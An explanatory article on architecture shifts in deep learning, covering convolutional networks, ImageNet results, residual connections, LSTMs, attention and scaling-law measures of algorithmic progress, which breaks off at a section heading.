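# Architecture shifts in deep learning: convolutional networks, transformers, diffusion models and the plateaus between them

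## What is an architecture, and when does a change of architecture count as a paradigm shift?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, learns a skill from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. It underlies the systems that recognize images, write text and code, and produce pictures from a description. Since 2012 researchers have changed the basic design of these networks several times. Convolutional networks became the dominant design for image recognition, transformers for language, and diffusion models for much of image generation. Researchers disagree about how much of the field's progress these changes explain, whether gains level off between one design and the next, and whether inventing a new design still requires a person. Part of the disagreement is over what to call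 a revolution, so one person may count one since 2012 and another seven while looking at the same history.

### Networks, training and compute

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a network that tells cats from dogs takes a color picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which amounts to 30,000 numbers, and turns it into a single 0 or 1. The network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned values (the weights, or parameters), adds up the products, and puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be no better than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

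Training sets the weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this on more examples. Hanada sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a straight line or a cubic curve to data points. In each case, someone chooses a form with free parameters, which for a network is its architecture, and a procedure finds the values that fit.

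A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so researchers test it on data they held back from training. A benchmark is a public, standardized test of this kind that lets different groups compare scores. The best known in vision is ImageNet, whose 2012 version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. For a standard text model, it is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model reads during training. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

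An architecture also builds in assumptions about the data, called its inductive bias. Convolution slides one small set of weights across an image, which assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Attention gives each position in a sequence a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Transformers, which use attention, have a weaker inductive bias than convolutional or recurrent networks. *What comes after transformers?* (Schneider, 2024) repeats the usual view that this makes transformers more adaptable but also means they need more data.

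### Architecture, objective and recipe

Arguments about progress often conflate the architecture, the training objective, and the training recipe. The architecture is the fixed pattern of operations, meaning what each layer computes and how the layers connect. The training objective is the quantity that training minimizes. The training recipe is everything else that shapes training, including the optimizer (the particular variant of gradient descent), the data, the schedule, and the split of compute between a bigger model and more text.

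Take a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading recurrent network for text before 2017, and put a transformer in its place while the task remains predicting the next word. That changes the architecture. A change of objective separates BERT from GPT, two early transformer language models. BERT's training hides words at random and has the model fill them in from the context on both sides, whereas GPT's has it predict each word from the ones before. (The example is not perfectly clean. The two models use different halves of the original transformer, and GPT blocks attention to later words.)

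The standard example of a change in the recipe is a correction from 2022. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to put most of a growing compute budget into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model named Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction changed no operation inside the network, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Schneider similarly traces the improvement in Llama 3, a 2024 model family from Meta, to more data, larger models and changes to the later stages of training, with no major change of architecture.

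### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

To say that one design beats another, researchers need a common currency, and they mostly use compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss. For text models, this is usually the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text can't be predicted perfectly. A sets the size of the part that compute can reduce, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute.

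The formula is a shorter form of one that Ho and colleagues take from Hoffmann's team, L = E + A′/N^a + B/D^b, which has separate terms for model size N and data D. Because compute C is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. Loss is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so α in the shorter formula equals ab/(a+b).

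A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the new design reaches the same loss with half the compute, the gain is 2. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat this gain as a function of scale. Under the scaling law, the gain is (A_old/A_new)^(1/α) at every budget if the two designs share E and α and differ only in A, but it grows with compute if the new design has the larger α. In their experiments, on models of under 30 million parameters, an LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loose target and 29 times to reach a stricter one. A single figure for the transformer's gain therefore means little without the scale at which it was measured.

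### A test for paradigm shifts

The word "paradigm" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who in 1962 described science as long periods of puzzle-solving under shared assumptions, interrupted by revolutions that overturn those assumptions. Critics complained that he used the word in too many ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, he came to distinguish a broad sense, all the commitments a scientific community shares, from a narrow one, the exemplar, which is a model solution that others copy and extend. The narrow sense suits neural networks better. Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms lack a common measure does not apply to them, because anyone can train an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and compare their losses.

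*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers a more practical way to classify changes, drawn from research on industrial innovation. It builds on the idea of a dominant design, a set of basic choices that engineers stop revisiting. Once the gasoline car had won, engineers did not reconsider steam for each new model. Henderson and Clark sort innovations by whether the core concepts behind the components change and whether the links between components change. For a maker of ceiling fans, a better blade changes neither, a portable fan keeps the motor and blade but links them differently, and central air conditioning changes both. Henderson and Clark say these are matters of degree, so some cases are borderline.

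A paradigm shift can be defined as the replacement of a field's default architecture or generative method (its procedure for producing new images, text or sound) by one that does the field's central job, such as carrying information from one word to another, through a different kind of operation. The definition does not depend on the size of the improvement.

**Residual connections.** By 2015 researchers had found that adding layers to a convolutional network eventually made it worse, even on its own training data. The extra layers could in principle have passed their input through unchanged and done no harm, but gradient descent did not find that solution. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) added the input of each block of layers back to its output, y = F(x) + x, so that a block could pass its input through unchanged by driving F to zero. On ImageNet,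 going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of a plain network from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered the error of a residual network from 27.88% to 25.03%. The residual connections added no parameters and used the same optimizer, and networks of 152 layers followed.

Adding shortcuts was a structural innovation, a new way of connecting operations, and few others have mattered as much. It still fails the test for a paradigm shift, because the new dominant design in vision was still a convolutional network. In Henderson and Clark's terms, shortcuts changed the links between components but not the components themselves.

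A **mixture-of-experts** layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. Adding experts can therefore increase the total number of weights with little increase in compute per token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) placed such a layer between two LSTM layers and ran four experts per word. At roughly the same compute per word, the version with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word) than the version with four. Developers later added mixture-of-experts layers to transformers, where they became common.

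The layer worked in the old paradigm and then in the new one, so it can hardly be what separates them. It changes how much a network can store for a given amount of arithmetic, but not how information travels between words. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier literature, put the layer's compute-equivalent gain at about 2.

**From LSTM to transformer.** Nobody disputes that the transformer meets the replacement half of the test, but whether its principle was new is more debatable. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a network without recurrence or convolution, but attention already existed as an add-on to recurrent networks, and the residual connections came from vision. A strict reader of Henderson and Clark could therefore classify the transformer as a rearrangement of existing parts. However, it removed recurrence, the operation that had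 carried information along a text for years. An LSTM must process words one at a time, while the number of sequential steps in an attention layer does not grow with the length of the text.

In an ordinary layer, the weights stay fixed once training ends. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that a transformer also constructs some of its weights from the text it is processing and then applies them. They think this makes it a new paradigm in a limited Kuhnian sense, without a complete break from deep learning. They concede that earlier designs also generated weights this way. An LSTM's gates depend on its input too, so their distinction is less clear than it looks. The removal of recurrence is a clearer change, and by that criterion the transformer does count as a paradigm shift.

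### How many shifts, and in which field?

Other definitions give very different totals. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, count one paradigm shift, starting with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They follow the careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through it, and for that purpose they treat everything since as part of the same shift. *The Evolution of Deep Learning* (2026) lists six architectural paradigms, including two kinds of image generator that coexisted. *A Decade of Deep Learning* (2024) lists seven pivotal architectures, including residual networks and Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, which is more a training objective than an architecture.

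Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, finds eight milestones within mixture-of-experts alone. Li's criteria are reasonable: a milestone adds a new design variable that engineers can adjust, moves the main bottleneck, and carries over to later designs. Residual connections would probably qualify. None of these lists is wrong for its purpose, but depending on the list, a forecaster could estimate anything from one shift in fourteen years to about one every two years.

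The stricter test needs an incumbent, which differs by field. The succession is simplest in text and messier in image generation, where *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) names four dominant families. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) compress images into short codes and decode them again. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes. Diffusion models remove noise step by step, and autoregressive transformers produce an image piece by piece. *Image Generation Models* (2026) adds flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a more direct path from noise to image.

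| Period | Image recognition | Text | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | Convolutional networks replace hand-designed features (AlexNet, 2012) | Recurrent networks, chiefly LSTMs, on the rise | No settled design; VAEs (2013) and GANs (2014) appear |
| 2015–2016 | Convolutional networks with residual connections (ResNet, 2015) | LSTMs, often with attention added | GANs |
| 2017–2019 | Convolutional networks | Transformers (2017) replace LSTMs | GANs |
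| 2020–2022 | Vision transformers (2020) pull ahead; a modernized convolutional network, ConvNeXt (2022), draws level | Transformers | Diffusion models replace GANs; autoregressive transformers develop alongside |
| 2023–2026 | Transformers lead most benchmarks; convolutional networks remain in use | Transformers, with a growing number of hybrid models | Diffusion and flow matching; hybrids with autoregressive transformers |

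The transformer first beat the LSTM at language, and diffusion models beat the GAN at generating images, so convolutional networks, transformers and diffusion models did not each replace the one before, as the history is sometimes told. The transformer reached image recognition three years after its success in language, and its victory over convolution there was narrower. Diffusion models competed with autoregressive transformers to generate images but did not replace them in language. A diffusion model also needs a network to remove the noise, and that network can be convolutional or a transformer.

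Three shifts in the table clearly pass the stricter test: convolutional networks in image recognition, transformers in text, and diffusion in image generation. The vision transformer is arguable because ConvNeXt caught up with it so soon.

Architectures are still changing. For text, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and finds more and more hybrid models, which mix full attention with cheaper layers that compress the past. The strongest openly available models still kept some way to look up individual earlier tokens. For image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes hybrids in which an autoregressive model plans the picture and a diffusion or flow model renders it. Such hybrids have not replaced anything yet, so they do not count as shifts here, though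 they would under a looser definition.

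## What did convolutional networks change, and when did their gains level off?

Of the three clear paradigm shifts, the move to convolutional networks in image recognition is the best documented. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest scored competing programs on the same task with similar images, which makes it possible to date the slowdown in gains and look for its causes.

### How convolution works

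A convolutional layer applies a filter, a small grid of weights, to one patch of the image at a time. If the filter covers 3×3 pixels of a color image, the patch holds 27 numbers, because each of the nine pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The layer multiplies these by the filter's 27 weights and adds the products to get one output. It then moves the filter over by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. The outputs form a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the patch resembled the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A layer normally has many filters and produces one channel from each.

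A layer that applies 64 such filters to a 224×224 image has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights. With a border of zeros around the image to keep the output grids the same size, the layer has 150,528 inputs and 3.2 million outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 480 billion weights, because it has a separate weight for each pair of input and output.

Two assumptions produce this saving. The first is that each output depends only on its own patch, which reduces the layer to about 87 million weights. The second is that all 50,176 positions can share one set of weights, which cuts this to 1,728. The layer still performs about 87 million multiplications per image, but with shared weights, a pattern learned in one corner can be detected everywhere else. Having fewer weights also makes training feasible, because 1.28 million labeled images could never determine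 480 billion weights.

A single 3×3 filter can detect only small patterns, so designers stack layers. An output of the second layer depends on a 5×5 patch of the original image, and an output of the third on a 7×7 patch. Most networks also shrink the grid at intervals. In He and colleagues' ResNets, the grid goes from 224 positions on a side to 7. The number of filters doubles whenever the side length halves, which keeps the arithmetic per layer about constant. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer turns the result into a score for each category.

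### The ImageNet contest

The contest's main score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five categories a program named matched the label. The organizers allowed five guesses because a photograph often shows several objects and the label names only one. The results below up to 2014 come from the organizers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The last two are the winners' own figures, from He and colleagues for ResNet and from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) for SENet.

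| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% | −9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | −36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (convolutional) | 11.7% | −29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | −43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | −47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | −37% over two years |

Yann LeCun's group used convolution to read handwritten zip codes in 1989. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a much larger network, with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. They trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, its error was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's on the same images.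 The runner-up still used hand-designed features, and its error of 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Comparisons between 2010 and 2012 are rough because the organizers changed some of the categories. By 2014 all the top teams relied on convolutional networks.

The two leading networks of 2014 were both deeper than AlexNet. VGG, which scored 7.3%, stacked up to 19 layers with weights, mostly of 3×3 filters. Three such layers cover the same area as one 7×7 filter, but with 27 weights instead of 49 for each pair of input and output channels, and with more nonlinear steps. VGG was still large. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) puts its 16-layer version at 138 million parameters. GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side and used 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels first, so it could be deeper and wider with little extra computation. The 2017 winner,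 SENet, added a block that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others.

The usual estimate of human error on this task, 5.1%, comes from one person, who practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 was 6.8%. A second person, who practiced on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on a smaller sample. The first annotator mostly made mistakes on fine distinctions (the dataset has more than 120 kinds of dog) and by forgetting that some categories were available. GoogLeNet did worse on small or thin objects and on photographs with color filters.

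*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with being first to beat the human error rate of 5.1%, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) had reported an error of 4.94% ten months before ResNet. It also warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, which was sensible given how the 5.1% was obtained.

### Why deeper networks failed, and how residual connections helped

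After VGG, the obvious next step was to add more layers, but very deep plain networks did worse than shallower ones, even on their training images. This rules out overfitting (memorizing the training examples) as the cause, because an overfitted network does well on its training images. With residual connections, y = x + F(x), deeper networks did better than shallower ones.

Another possible cause of the plain networks' failure was the vanishing gradient. To calculate how a change in an early layer affects the final loss, gradient descent multiplies together the effects of all the layers in between. If each layer halves the signal, 34 layers reduce it by a factor of about 17 billion. A residual block has the derivative 1 + F′(x) instead of F′(x), so part of the signal always passes through undiminished (apart from the nonlinear function after each addition). He and colleagues nevertheless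 doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, because their plain networks already used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer, and the gradients did not become too small. Residual connections solved the problem, but the researchers could not fully explain what had caused it. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, though training them three times as long did not fix the problem.

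Residual connections also worked in networks much deeper than ImageNet needed. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best residual network of the same depth reached 6.43%. He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. Its training error fell below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than the 110-layer residual network's. They attributed this to overfitting, because the network was too large for such a small dataset. The outputs of F were also generally smaller than those of plain layers, and smaller still in deeper networks, which fits the idea that each block makes only a small correction to its input.

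Residual connections were clearly the easiest way to build very deep networks, but they may have contributed less to the record fall in error in 2015 than the timing suggests. Szegedy (2016), in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, reported that Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet without residual connections, performed about as well as the winning ResNet. Adding residual connections to Inception networks made training much faster but improved the final accuracy only slightly. The winning entry in 2015 also combined the outputs of six networks. The best single network had an error of 4.49% on a separate set of 50,000 validation images.

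### Did the gains level off?

Measured by the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest, the gains from convolutional networks slowed after 2015. The error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, by 3.1 in 2015, and by only 1.3 over the next two years combined. An error of 3.57% can't fall by another nine points, but the proportional reduction also shrank, from 47% in 2015 to about 21% a year afterwards. The contest then dropped its classification track because, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the benchmark had served its purpose. The slowdown has at least three possible explanations: the score had little room left to improve, the labels were wrong, or researchers had run out of design ideas.

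Top-5 error had little room left to fall, but it is a lenient measure. One version of SENet, tested on a single view of each image, had a top-5 error of 4.47% and a top-1 error of 18.68%, meaning that its first prediction differed from the label on almost one image in five. Top-1 accuracy kept improving for several more years. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) listed a best result of 90.2%, compared with about 81% for SENet.

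Much of that later gain came from extra training images, which the contest's main track did not allow. Bello and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on ImageNet alone and found that error fell as a power law in compute for smaller networks but not for larger ones. Adding hundreds of millions of images raised accuracy further. The convolutional network NFNet reached 89.2% this way, slightly ahead of an early vision transformer at 88.6%. Convolutional networks had therefore not reached their limit in 2017, when the training set constrained accuracy more than the architecture did.

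Some of ImageNet's original labels were wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation images. Models that improved on the original labels still tended to improve on the new ones, but the connection had weakened over time. Some models that were recent at the time agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) went further in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, having seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A program that always named something in the picture could therefore match at most about 88% of the original labels. It would do worse in practice because a third of the images show objects from several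 categories, and it would often have to guess which object had been labelled.

Without the images that have no valid category, this ceiling is about 91.4%. The best model that Volkov and colleagues tested, a vision transformer named EVA-02, scored 91.3%. Yet it misclassified about 3% of the images that have a single, correct label, so it must have matched some of the wrong labels to come so close to the ceiling. Models trained on ImageNet apparently learn patterns in how the dataset was labeled. Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, but it raised the scores of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, which learn mainly from other data, by 5 to 6 points.

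Top-1 accuracy on the original labels is thus no longer informative near 90%. Label errors are a weaker explanation for the slowdown in top-5 improvement between 2015 and 2017, because five guesses can include both the true object and a mistaken label. The contest's organizers attributed only 5 errors in their sample of 1,500 images to wrong labels, although they examined mistakes rather than relabeling the whole sample.

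### Old networks with new training recipes

The contest never separated the effect of the architecture from the effects of everything that changed along with it, so its results cannot show whether design ideas had run out. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) describe a published accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and noise. They point out that researchers usually compare a new architecture trained with a new recipe to an old architecture trained with an old one.

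"ResNet Strikes Back" left the 50-layer ResNet of 2015 unchanged and raised its top-1 accuracy from 75.3% to 80.4% by changing only how it was trained, with a newer optimizer, a different loss function, and stronger distortion and blending of the training images. Part of the gain came from extra compute, since training took 600 passes through the data instead of 90. But the procedure that used the least compute, with 100 passes over smaller images, still reached 78.1% with a little over half the original training compute.

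Wightman and colleagues then applied the same recipes to other networks. In previously published results, a large SENet had scored 81.3%, against 78.3% for the 152-layer ResNet. With the longest recipe, the ResNet scored 82.0% and the SENet 81.7%, though the ResNet used little more than half as much arithmetic per image. A difference of 0.3 points between single runs means little, but SENet's three-point lead had gone. With the recipe that needed the least compute, SENet still led by 1.3 points. All of these recipes had been tuned for the 50-layer ResNet, so they may not suit either of the larger networks.

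The training recipe can change which architecture scores higher. The 50-layer ResNet scored 79.9% against 79.6% for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, when both used a recipe tuned for the ResNet, but 79.2% against 80.4% when both used one tuned for DeiT-S. Scores also vary with the random seed, ranging from 79.5% to 80.0% across 100 otherwise identical runs of the same ResNet.

Bello and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with a 200-layer ResNet. Better training alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small design changes, one of them SENet's block, brought it to 83.4%. About three quarters of the gain came from training, though that share depends somewhat on the order of the changes, because the design changes were added last and the steps interact. For example, longer training at first lowered accuracy by half a point and helped only after they added methods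 to reduce overfitting. Their largest network reached 84.4%, close to the 84.7% of EfficientNet-B7, a 2019 network designed partly by automated search. Each training step took about a third as long as EfficientNet-B7's.

These results support a limited version of the claim that researchers had run out of design ideas. Changes to convolutional networks after 2015 did improve accuracy, but often by a point or less, and earlier comparisons had attributed gains from the training recipe to architecture. It is also unclear how much of the improvement before 2015 came from architecture. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who took LeCun's 1989 network, added modern techniques one by one, and cut its error by more than half without more data or compute.

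### The compute needed for the same accuracy

Designers were also trying to improve efficiency, not just accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in the efficiency of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

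GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in 2014. ShuffleNet, designed to run on little compute, needed 21 times less in 2017 and 25 times less in its 2018 version, and a small EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019. By these figures, the compute requirement halved about once a year up to GoogLeNet and about every year and a half after it. Progress slowed but hardly plateaued, even as the contest's top-5 error flattened over the same years. Researchers were still finding useful ideas in convolutional design, many of them aimed at reducing compute.

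The factor of 44 depends partly on how training was measured. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 would lower the factor to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule of the later networks, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They named several likely causes of the overall gain, including batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections, automated search and better-chosen network sizes, but did not measure how much each contributed.

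Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu raised a more basic objection, that the answer depends heavily on the chosen target. An easy target makes new methods look unimportant because an old network can reach it with a bit more compute, while an old network may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute. They calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues later saw the same effect in language, where the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target got stricter. Hernandez and Brown had also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and found a similar halving time of 17 months, but they based that result on just two networks.

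To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to published results, drawing on a dataset of 124 vision models. In simplified form it is

1 − P ≈ A/C^a + B/D^b

where P is top-1 accuracy, C is training compute and D is the number of training images. A and B shrink by a fixed percentage each year as methods improve. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes the earlier estimate of 16, so the two studies don't really conflict. Nearly all the improvement was in the use of compute. The fit showed no clear gain in how much the models learned from each image.

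They also broke down the improvement from one model to another by cause. From AlexNet to the 50-layer ResNet, better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer, the shares were 44% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 12% for data. Compute and data together therefore accounted for more of the improvement in the second comparison, which fits the finding that the largest gains after 2017 needed more images.

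Neither study shows how much new architectures contributed, because "algorithms" here also includes the training recipe. The nine-month figure is also not evidence against a plateau. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed the same percentage improvement every year, so their formula would average out a slowdown.

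## Why did transformers displace recurrent networks, and then convolutional ones?

While convolutional networks dominated image recognition, most leading text systems used LSTMs. Transformers, introduced in 2017, displaced LSTMs within a few years and began to displace convolutional networks in 2020. In text, direct comparisons show a clear advantage for the transformer architecture. In vision, most of the advantage disappeared once researchers trained convolutional networks the same way and gave them some of the same design details.

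### How an LSTM remembers

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. At step t it updates each number in the memory as follows:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

Here c_(t−1) is the old value and g_t is new content calculated from the current token. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates them from the current token and its own previous output. A third gate sets how much of the memory to use in the output at that step.

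Suppose one number in the network's memory records that the subject of a sentence is plural. If its forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the value remains after 100 tokens, but at 0.9 almost nothing does. The same factor applies to the training signal as it travels back through the text, so a gate near 1 also helps the network learn connections between distant words. Simpler recurrent networks pass their whole memory through a nonlinear function at every step, and their training signal tends to fade much sooner.

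This design has two drawbacks. First, the network cannot process token 1,000 until it has processed the 999 before it, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Developers can train on many texts at the same time, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that a chip's memory holds fewer texts when they are long. Second, the LSTM's own memory has a fixed size, so a whole page has to fit into the same 1,000 numbers as a short sentence.

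### Had recurrent networks stalled?

By 2017 researchers had published several replacements for the LSTM cell (the arrangement of gates and memory) and reported better scores for them. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared two of these with the plain LSTM. One was the recurrent highway network, which performs several processing steps per token, and the other was found by an automated search through thousands of candidate cells. All the models had the same number of parameters, and an automatic tuner chose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout for each.

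The plain LSTM had the lowest, and so best, perplexity on both word-level datasets. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, it scored 58.3 with 24 million parameters, compared with 59.7 for the searched cell and 62.2 for the highway network. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large, the figures were 65.9, 69.8 and 75.6. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 large enough to be reliable. On a third dataset, where models predict one character at a time, the LSTM and the highway network practically tied. Both did slightly worse than the highway network's published result, probably because they trained for only about a tenth as long.

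These results suggest that the design of recurrent cells had stalled, even though scores were still improving. In 2014 an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank, and the tuned version's was about a quarter lower. Much of that gain came from the training recipe and small changes around the cell. The tuned LSTM's perplexity rose to 64.5 without a newer form of dropout, and to 63.2 when the input and output used separate word embeddings instead of sharing them.

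The evidence is limited because Melis and colleagues tested only two rivals, and on small datasets, preventing memorization helps more than being able to absorb a lot of text. Merity and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, agreed that a well-tuned LSTM could beat more complex designs, but noted that earlier attempts to extend this success to larger datasets had failed. They turned to faster implementations of recurrent networks because experiments on that much text otherwise took too long.

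### Attention as an addition to recurrence

Attention was introduced to address the fixed-size memory of recurrent networks. In 2014 a typical neural translation system consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one list of numbers, from which a decoder wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this list was a bottleneck, so they kept the encoder's output for every source word. For each word of the translation, a small network scored how relevant each source word was, and the decoder received an average of the encoder's outputs, weighted by those scores.

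They tested this on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a score out of 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, the system without attention scored 17.82 and the one with attention scored 26.75. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the system with attention scored 21.50. Without attention, quality fell sharply as sentences got longer, whereas the best attention model showed no decline even at 50 words or more. After longer training, it scored 28.45, still behind the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional phrase-based system, but it was slightly ahead on sentences made up entirely of words in its vocabulary.

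Attention had largely solved the memory problem in translation. But the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training had to process each sentence one token at a time.

### The attention formula

The attention layer in a transformer calculates weighted averages within a single text. It first multiplies each token's vector (its list of numbers) by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The query describes what would be relevant to the token, the key describes what the token can provide to other tokens, and the value holds the information it passes on. These descriptions are loose because training determines what the vectors represent.

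To score how relevant token j is to token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query and j's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The scores can be negative and don't add up to 1, so they can't serve as weights yet. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes every weight positive and the sum 1. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole calculation is

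Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. To see why the formula divides by √d, suppose the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product then has variance d, so a typical score is about √d in size, or 8 for d = 64. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect, which leaves gradient descent with little to work with. Dividing by √d brings typical scores back to about 1.

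As an example, we can calculate the new vector for "bank" in the text "river bank flooded", using d = 4 and the query (1, 1, 1, 1) for "bank". The keys and values below are invented.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| flooded | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

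The weight for "river" is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). The new vector for "bank" therefore comes mostly from "river", which could help later layers tell a riverbank from a financial bank. Without the division by √4, the weight on "river" would have been 0.867.

The layer does the same for "river" and "flooded", and it can do all three calculations at once. A model that predicts the next word must not use later words during training, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The weights for "bank" would then be 0.731 on "river" and 0.269 on "bank" itself.

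### What the transformer removed

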